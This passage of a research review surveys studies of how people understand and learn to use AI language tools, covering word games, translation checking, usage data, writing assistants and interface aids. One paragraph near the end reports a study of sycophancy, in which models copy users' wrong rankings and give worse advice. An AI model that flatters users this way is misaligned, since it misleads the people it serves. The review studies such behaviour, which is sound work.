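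The researchers had to understand WordBot themselves before they could judge whether players did, and its design did not predict its behaviour well. The database contained plenty of information about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but WordBot's hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers therefore described WordBot partly by analysing the hints it gave.

In the main experiment, 89 people played either 5 or 10 rounds online and then answered a survey about how WordBot worked. Both groups gave much the same answers. Gero later wrote that such players needed many rounds, and five extra rounds were evidently not enough. Players who won at least as often as the median player had a more accurate picture of WordBot than the rest. The table gives the average ratings for these two groups, where a higher number means stronger agreement.

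| Statement about WordBot | Winners | Losers | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts its hints to wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | It rarely did |
| It remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | It never did |
| It gives many antonyms as hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of the time |
| It knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | 35% of hints were bad |
| It knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | 11% of hints were bad |

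Only the first three differences between winners and losers were statistically significant. The experiment can't show whether better understanding led to more wins or winning made WordBot easier to understand. People who are good at word games may also be good at working out how a partner plays, although self-rated familiarity with word games did not predict who won.

Neither group noticed much difference between WordBot's knowledge of food and of places, although its hints about places were bad three times as often. Gero and colleagues suggest that players had not used the system enough to notice. Players could see in every round whether the hints responded to their guesses, but they saw at most ten target words across all topics. A language tool handles far more topics than WordBot, so even a daily user will have little experience of most of them.

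The researchers also had 11 people play while thinking aloud. The most common remarks, 18 out of 100, expressed surprise, distress or mistrust at something WordBot had done. Some players were slow to fault it and invented reasons for bad hints. Others blamed it at once and were slow to see that they had misunderstood a sensible hint, such as an antonym. Players often changed their minds when the game revealed the target word, a kind of feedback that language tools rarely give their users.

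Whom players blame for a failure may affect how much they learn about a tool. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (Villareale and Zhu, 2021) describes a game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a particular word without saying it themselves. Players who blamed themselves for a failure ("I could have asked the question differently") tended to discover more about the speaker. Some worked out that it probably responded to keywords and began to phrase questions like web searches. Players who blamed the speaker kept asking questions that made sense to them. These are preliminary observations from a single game session. Luger and Sellen's interviewees who blamed themselves for a voice assistant's failures sometimes just felt stupid, perhaps because they needed the assistant to do something and were not playing a game.

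### Learning to spot a bad translation

The clearest evidence that people can learn where an AI system fails comes from speech translation. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people recorded French passages with an English machine translation of each sentence. Each passage came with a multiple-choice question in English. For every sentence, participants either accepted the translation or asked for a professional one. A separate AI system then answered the question from the resulting text, so participants could not make up for a bad translation with their own general knowledge.

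The researchers chose 16 passages. In 11, a translation error made the system answer wrongly, and the other five were translated correctly. A right answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence the participant had sent for retranslation. In a four-sentence passage, one request reduced the reward to 9 points and two reduced it to 6. Participants who missed the sentence that caused the wrong answer lost 6 points.

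Under this scoring, people who can't tell good translations from bad ones earn almost no points. If every passage had four sentences and each faulty passage had one bad sentence, someone who accepted everything would average slightly less than zero, and someone who had everything retranslated would get exactly zero. Choosing sentences at random would earn about 2 points per passage at best, while always picking out the bad sentence would earn an average of about 10.

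Scores rose overall across the 16 passages. People with intermediate French improved fastest. Fluent speakers improved more slowly, possibly because they did well from the start. Scores fell for the 13 people with only basic French. They asked for more and more retranslations to avoid the penalty, so they seem to have learned that the translations were often wrong without learning which ones.

Participants responded most to surface signs in the English text, such as incomplete sentences. They found it hardest to detect errors linked to the topic, even though the system translated sports reports worse than science. This limits how far the result applies to language tools. Their wrong answers are usually complete and fluent, so learning to distrust broken sentences would do little to help people spot them.

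Han and colleagues also showed one group the system's written transcript of the spoken French and highlighted suspected errors for another. Participants who saw the transcripts learned the most about how the system fails. Highlighting improved accuracy, but participants came to rely on it and learned less.

The groups were small, and the researchers assigned people to them partly by how well they rated translations during the study. Participants who quickly learned to judge translations might therefore have counted as more proficient in French, which would exaggerate the link between knowing French and learning. The link is still plausible, because someone who knows no French can notice that an English sentence is odd but cannot tell that the translation is wrong. Similarly, a lawyer who asks a language tool about rent law can probably spot errors that a tenant would miss.

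### Do experienced users succeed more often?

Experiments last an hour or so, while people use language tools for years. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) analyzed a million conversations from one week in February 2026 and found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts the difference at about 5 percentage points. The difference shrank to 3 points when Anthropic compared similar tasks, and was about 4 when it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

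A difference of 4 points means one more success in every 25 conversations, a modest gain from six months of practice, though it would add up for someone who uses the tool all day. The drop from 5 points to 3 suggests that part of the raw gap comes from what people ask for. Long-term users may have learned which tasks to give the tool, which is a kind of understanding. Anthropic also reports that long-term users attempt higher-value tasks, while newcomers, according to The Decoder, tend to ask for things like haikus and sports scores.

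The Decoder concludes that getting good results is a skill that improves with practice. The data fit this conclusion but do not establish it, because Anthropic compared different people in the same week instead of following the same people over time. People who get poor results may stop using the tool. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 75 percent of their conversations and the other half in 55 percent, so that newcomers average 65 percent. If the less successful half are a little under half as likely to be using the tool six months later, those who remain will average 69 percent, which is 4 points higher even if nobody has learned anything. People who signed up early may also have already been more skilled.

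Anthropic measured success by having Claude read anonymised transcripts and judge whether each conversation had achieved its goal. But a transcript does not show whether the user later found a mistake. If experienced users state their goals more clearly, Claude may also recognise their successes more easily. And a user can succeed more often without getting better at predicting when the tool will fail.

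### Lessons that stop being true

People eventually stop having to think about how most machines work. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, argue that this does not happen with language tools because companies keep updating them. They interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used such tools, about how their use of the tools and trust in them had changed.

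The students described a cycle in which a failure, such as an invented fact, alerts them to a risk. They deal with it, for example by checking every claim or no longer using the tool for certain tasks. They then settle on a reason to keep using the tool, such as the time it saves or the fear of falling behind colleagues who use it, until the next failure starts the cycle again. Their idea of the tool develops in the process, mostly by becoming more specific about which tasks they can give it.

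An update can make this knowledge out of date. The interviews ran from May to September 2025, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, so a student interviewed in May may have described a different ChatGPT from one interviewed in September. If a fault disappears, users may go on avoiding the task, as Siri and Alexa users did. If a new fault appears, they will not be looking for it. A student who checks every reference is still safe after an update, but one who has learned that the tool's references are reliable may accept false ones.

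Viana and colleagues relied on the students' own accounts and did not test whether the students could predict a tool's behaviour. They also draw on earlier research showing that people forgive a machine more readily when they regard it as a social actor that can slip up. Someone who sees a wrong answer as a slip has less reason to ask whether the tool is unreliable on that subject, so she can see many errors without learning much from them.

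### A mistake that use does not reveal

Some wrong beliefs survive because nothing ever appears to go wrong. For example, a programmer may believe that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. Sanchez and colleagues offer this case as an illustration, not a recorded incident, but the mistake is easy to make. Programmers often use the list to keep passwords out of shared copies of a project, so they may come to think of the listed files as private.

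The list only determines which files the version-control program skips. It doesn't lock them, and an agent that runs commands on the programmer's computer can usually open any file that she can, unless the product or her settings forbid it. Her experience may even reinforce her mistake, because some search programs leave out the listed files by default, and an agent that uses one could work on her project for weeks without opening them.

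Then the project fails to connect to its database, and she asks the agent to find out why. It opens the file with the connection settings, which also contains the password, and the product sends the contents to the company that runs the model. The agent finds and fixes the error, so she sees the request as a success and, if anything, will trust the agent more. Unless she reads the log of the files it opened, she won't know that she should change the password.

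She could have tested her belief in a minute by adding a harmless file to the list and asking the agent to show its contents in the chat. But she would have thought to do this only if she already doubted that the list protected her.

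## Does understanding the tool better lead to using it better?

A more accurate mental model can lead directly to safer use. For example, a programmer who knew that her coding agent could read the files listed in .gitignore would have kept her password somewhere else. Experiments that taught people how a system works have found smaller and less consistent benefits. In one experiment, the people who had learned more submitted letters with more mistakes.

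### Lessons about a music recommender

The older evidence is mildly encouraging. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested AuPair, an internet radio program they had built. A listener starts a station by naming an artist and can then adjust it by rating songs, saying that a song is too mellow, or adding a guideline such as a strong preference for garage rock.

Sixty-two people, only one of whom knew any computer science, used the music program AuPair for five days. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and 30 people, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how the program picks songs. They learned, for instance, that AuPair treats artists as similar when people describe their music in similar words, and that distinctive words count for more than common ones. A listener who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer her station better than "oldies".

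The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions, such as how to get more music by artists similar to the Beatles. Each answer gained or lost up to four points, depending on how sure the person was. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on both the first and fifth days. Neither group's average changed much in between, so people learned little about AuPair's workings just by using it. Those without the extra lesson still became more confident in their explanations, rising from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same level as the other group.

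Neither the extra lesson nor a high score on the fifth day made people more satisfied with their playlists. People whose scores rose during the study were more likely to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, although the change in score explained only about 7 percent of the variation in that rating. The link between rising scores and satisfaction just missed statistical significance. Among people who had the extra lesson, those whose understanding improved most also made more adjustments (a correlation of 0.39), but the other group showed no such link.

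Kulesza and colleagues conclude that people correct a system more efficiently when they start with a sound mental model of it and improve that model. But people who were more interested in AuPair, the music recommender in the study, may have both learned more about it and found the effort worthwhile. Satisfaction was also a rough measure of success, because some listeners wanted artists that AuPair's library lacked.

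### A writing assistant with planted mistakes

Rismani and colleagues also expected people to use a language tool better if they understood it better. They selected 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave each up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The participants used a modified version of CoAuthor, an editor that suggests up to five ways to continue the text when the writer presses Tab. GPT-3.5 wrote the suggestions, and the researchers had it add a grammar or spelling mistake to two out of every five.

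Before writing, each participant watched one of two videos. A four-minute video covered only how to use the editor. A nine-minute video also explained how the editor worked, for example that it filters the model's suggestions before showing them. The longer video improved understanding. In a quiz afterwards, 79 percent of its viewers knew about the filtering, compared with 21 percent of the others.

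Rismani and colleagues predicted that people who understood the editor better would accept fewer flawed suggestions. In an earlier pilot study with eight people, 11 percent of the suggestions people accepted contained mistakes if they knew how the editor worked, compared with 22 percent if they knew only how to use it.

The main experiment pointed in the opposite direction. The figures for flawed suggestions were 23 percent among people who knew how the editor worked and 15 percent among the rest, a gap that could still be due to chance (p = 0.084). The difference was clearer relative to the length of the letters, at about 11 flawed suggestions per 1,000 words for the informed group and 6 for the others. The informed group's finished letters also contained more mistakes according to Grammarly, a program that checks grammar and spelling. That difference was about two thirds of the typical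 spread within a group (effect size 0.67). The researchers' ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ between the groups.

Viewers of the longer video also rated the editor easier to use (4.4 out of 5 against 3.9, an effect size of 0.60), but the difference did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were comparing several ratings. Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as one possible explanation for the whole pattern. People who had heard how the system worked may have thought it more competent and checked it less. They may also have focused more on the content of the suggestions than on the spelling.

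However, the extra knowledge did not make anyone careless. Two in five suggestions contained mistakes, so if someone had ignored mistakes when choosing, about 40 percent of the suggestions she accepted would have contained them. The share was much lower in both groups.

The evidence that understanding did harm is not very strong. Only 42 percent of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in flawed suggestions accepted per word was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). They did not make the same adjustment for the mistakes that Grammarly counted. The participants were also novices who wrote one kind of text and faced one kind of error. Spotting a misspelt word takes good English and some patience, and knowing how the model works does not help.

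This may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. AuPair's extra lesson taught listeners facts they could act on, such as which words steer a station well. CoAuthor's longer video explained the filtering, which doesn't help a writer find the mistakes. Writers would probably have gained more from hearing that two in five suggestions contained a mistake, which neither video covered.

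Learning about a system can also change people's trust in it without changing what they do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed their own chatbots, and some saw a display of personality traits read from the model's internal activity. The display increased their trust in their chatbots but made no measurable difference to the chatbots' personalities. By contrast, in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on an AI system after hearing about values it might have.

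### Showing how the tool works during use

Designers can also show people more of how the tool works while they use it. *AI Chains* (2021) divided a task into steps and gave each step its own prompt, which users could read and edit. One chain turned notes about someone's presentation into friendly advice. Its first prompt listed the problems, the second suggested improvements for each, and the third combined them into a paragraph. Twenty people at a large software company did a task once with a chain and once with a single text box. Both versions ran on LaMDA, the model behind Wordcraft.

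Participants felt more in control with the chain (6.2 against 4.5 out of 7) and rated it more transparent. Two judges who did not know which version had produced each result preferred the chain's results 85 and 80 percent of the time. About half of participants' attempts with the text box reran the same prompt, compared with 36 percent with the chain.

The researchers had designed the chains, so the better results may come from a sensible division of the work and not from users' understanding. But many users had learned enough to improve the chain, since 15 of the 20 suggested a change to it and 11 got their own change to work. A chain could also help the writer with the two-page memo. If its first step listed the memo's points, she would see the legal department's reservation in the list and could mark it as essential.

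Designers can also show users how uncertain a model is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw the answer as a diagram of claims and arguments, with an uncertainty figure for each. A fourth saw the answer's words shaded red, with darker shades where the model was less certain.

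None of these displays helped people answer more accurately. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often. Those who saw the diagram opened the links in an answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people shown no uncertainty, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that models are often confident when they are wrong, so the displays may have given too little warning. Plain words may work better than graphics. The researchers cite an experiment in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version was less effective.

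Written reasoning has a similar drawback. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people trusted a model's reasoning mostly when they agreed with its conclusion, and the more they agreed, the fewer errors they found in the steps. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research finding that highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive. Similarly, people in the speech-translation study came to depend on highlighted errors and learned more from plain transcripts. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether people use a tool better after reading the rules its developer has published for its behaviour.

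### Help with wording

Some tools spare users the work of finding the right words. *Promptile* (2026) lets people reuse prompts from their own past conversations. Participants said this took less effort than writing new ones and reminded them of phrasings they had forgotten. But reusing prompts would preserve bad habits along with good ones. Someone who wrongly believes that "think like an expert" improves every answer would find the phrase among her past prompts each time.

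Other designers replace part of the written prompt with on-screen controls. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that detects ways a text's style could vary and lets the user adjust them, so she can recognise what she wants without having to describe it. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares controls of this kind with plain prompting. Its 12 participants all used language tools every day, so the comparison provides little evidence about beginners, who have the most trouble with wording.

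Automatic rewriting does the whole job for the user. *TAPR* (2026) describes a small model that turns a vague request into a clear, detailed prompt for a larger one. This may well produce better answers, but if a product does not show users the new prompt, it adds another hidden step. The tenant who asks whether her landlord "can" raise her rent might get an answer about the law or about her lease, and she could not tell which question the larger model had received.

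A tool can also ask users what they mean. Researchers often judge such methods by the quality of the output. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), for example, scores answers to short prompts, to prompts improved with a checklist, and to prompts that have the model ask questions first. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how carefully people read the answer afterwards.

In one study, 180 people considered everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each decision had three firm requirements, such as having the lock in place within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions, such as whether they would rather fit the lock themselves, and then followed their preferences. Each person judged three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements.

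People who had answered the assistant's questions felt that it understood them better and were more satisfied with it. They also spent less time reading its recommendations, 55 seconds on average against 81, and were more likely to accept them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They accepted 60 percent of faulty recommendations when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it did not. For example, someone who has just told the assistant that she wants a professional to fit the lock may be pleased to see one recommended and overlook that he cannot come for two weeks.

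Some of the extra acceptance was justified, since the assistant had considered people's preferences and fewer of them asked for changes to suit their taste. Zheng and colleagues also set the number of faulty recommendations in advance. In ordinary use, a tool that asks good questions should make fewer mistakes, which might make up for the less careful reading.

### Source links

The best-tested remedy for the third barrier, unknown training data, is to link answers to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A made-up assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

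The table compares these aids with those tested by Villavicencio and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues. It shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers with and without each aid. Overall acceptance rates differ between studies because the tasks were different.

| Aid | Study | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
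| Explanation | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Explanation and source links | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 67% → 80% | 78% → 77% |
| Clarifying questions | Zheng and colleagues | 61% → 76% | 39% → 52% |
| Words shaded by uncertainty | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| Uncertainty bar | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |
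| Diagram with uncertainty | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% |

An aid that helps people judge answers should make them accept more right ones and fewer wrong ones. Only source links clearly did both. Explanations, clarifying questions and shaded words mostly made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Adding an explanation removed most of the links' benefit on wrong answers, and language tools usually explain their answers without being asked.

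People opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. Someone who opened one could often see that Theta was wrong. The researchers had checked that the linked sources were real and relevant, which users can't always expect. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises research in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant, although their trust usually fell once they checked. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer only weakly.

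Researchers still don't seem to have run a comparable test of stated knowledge cutoffs or data-tracing tools. To test cutoffs, they could tell half the participants a tool's cutoff date, then ask everyone which of its answers about recent events they would rely on.

### Teaching users or changing tools

With these remedies, a company or school can try to give users a more accurate model of the tool, or designers can build tools that people can use well without one.

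Teaching can improve results, at least on measures close to what was taught. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model going through its training rated their AI literacy higher than a comparison group did (55.2 against 51.4 points, with about 140 people in each group). These self-ratings do not show that they will use a tool better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which comes closer to actual use, reports that a short workshop at a French middle school improved how pupils managed their use of a language model during science exercises. But the researchers had to assign whole classes by timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start.

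Teaching users about a language model does not correct the model's own faults. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with users even when the users are wrong. A lesson on AI and prompting improved the advice users got, because the model copied their wrong rankings less directly. But their errors still affected its replies, which lowered the quality of the advice and the users' own results.

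A lesson's content probably matters more than its depth. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes simple reports on a model's expected behavior, because a benchmark score of 85 percent means little to most people. Such reports could correct the false inferences that Vafa and colleagues measured, for example, by warning that a tool good at calculus may still fail at something easier. They would describe what the tool gets wrong, which neither CoAuthor video did. But they would need revising with every model update, and many users would not read them.

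Changing the tool helps people who never take a lesson, but it can limit what they can do. Subramonyam and colleagues compare interfaces by how many functions they offer, how loosely users can state what they want, and how far the output is fixed in advance. A calculator has a few set functions and gives one result, while ChatGPT accepts almost any request and can answer it in many ways. A button that shortened a memo and kept every figure and caveat would be nearly as predictable as the bold button, but nobody could provide a button for every request people now type into a text box.

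Rismani and colleagues suggest that improving a tool's controls may matter more than improving users' understanding of it. Their participants felt in control whichever video they had seen, mainly because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted them, edit them and turn them down. But feeling in control did not stop people from accepting mistakes, and participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked less when the tool became more pleasant to use. Even a tool that requires less understanding should therefore make its answers easy to check.

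Changing the tool seems the better choice when the user has something to check the answer against. If the rent answer links to the city's notice, the tenant can compare the figure and the year without knowing about cutoffs or sampling. A link would not help the memo's writer, because the mistake is something missing. The writer needs either to know that short versions tend to lose reservations or to have a tool that lists what it left out.
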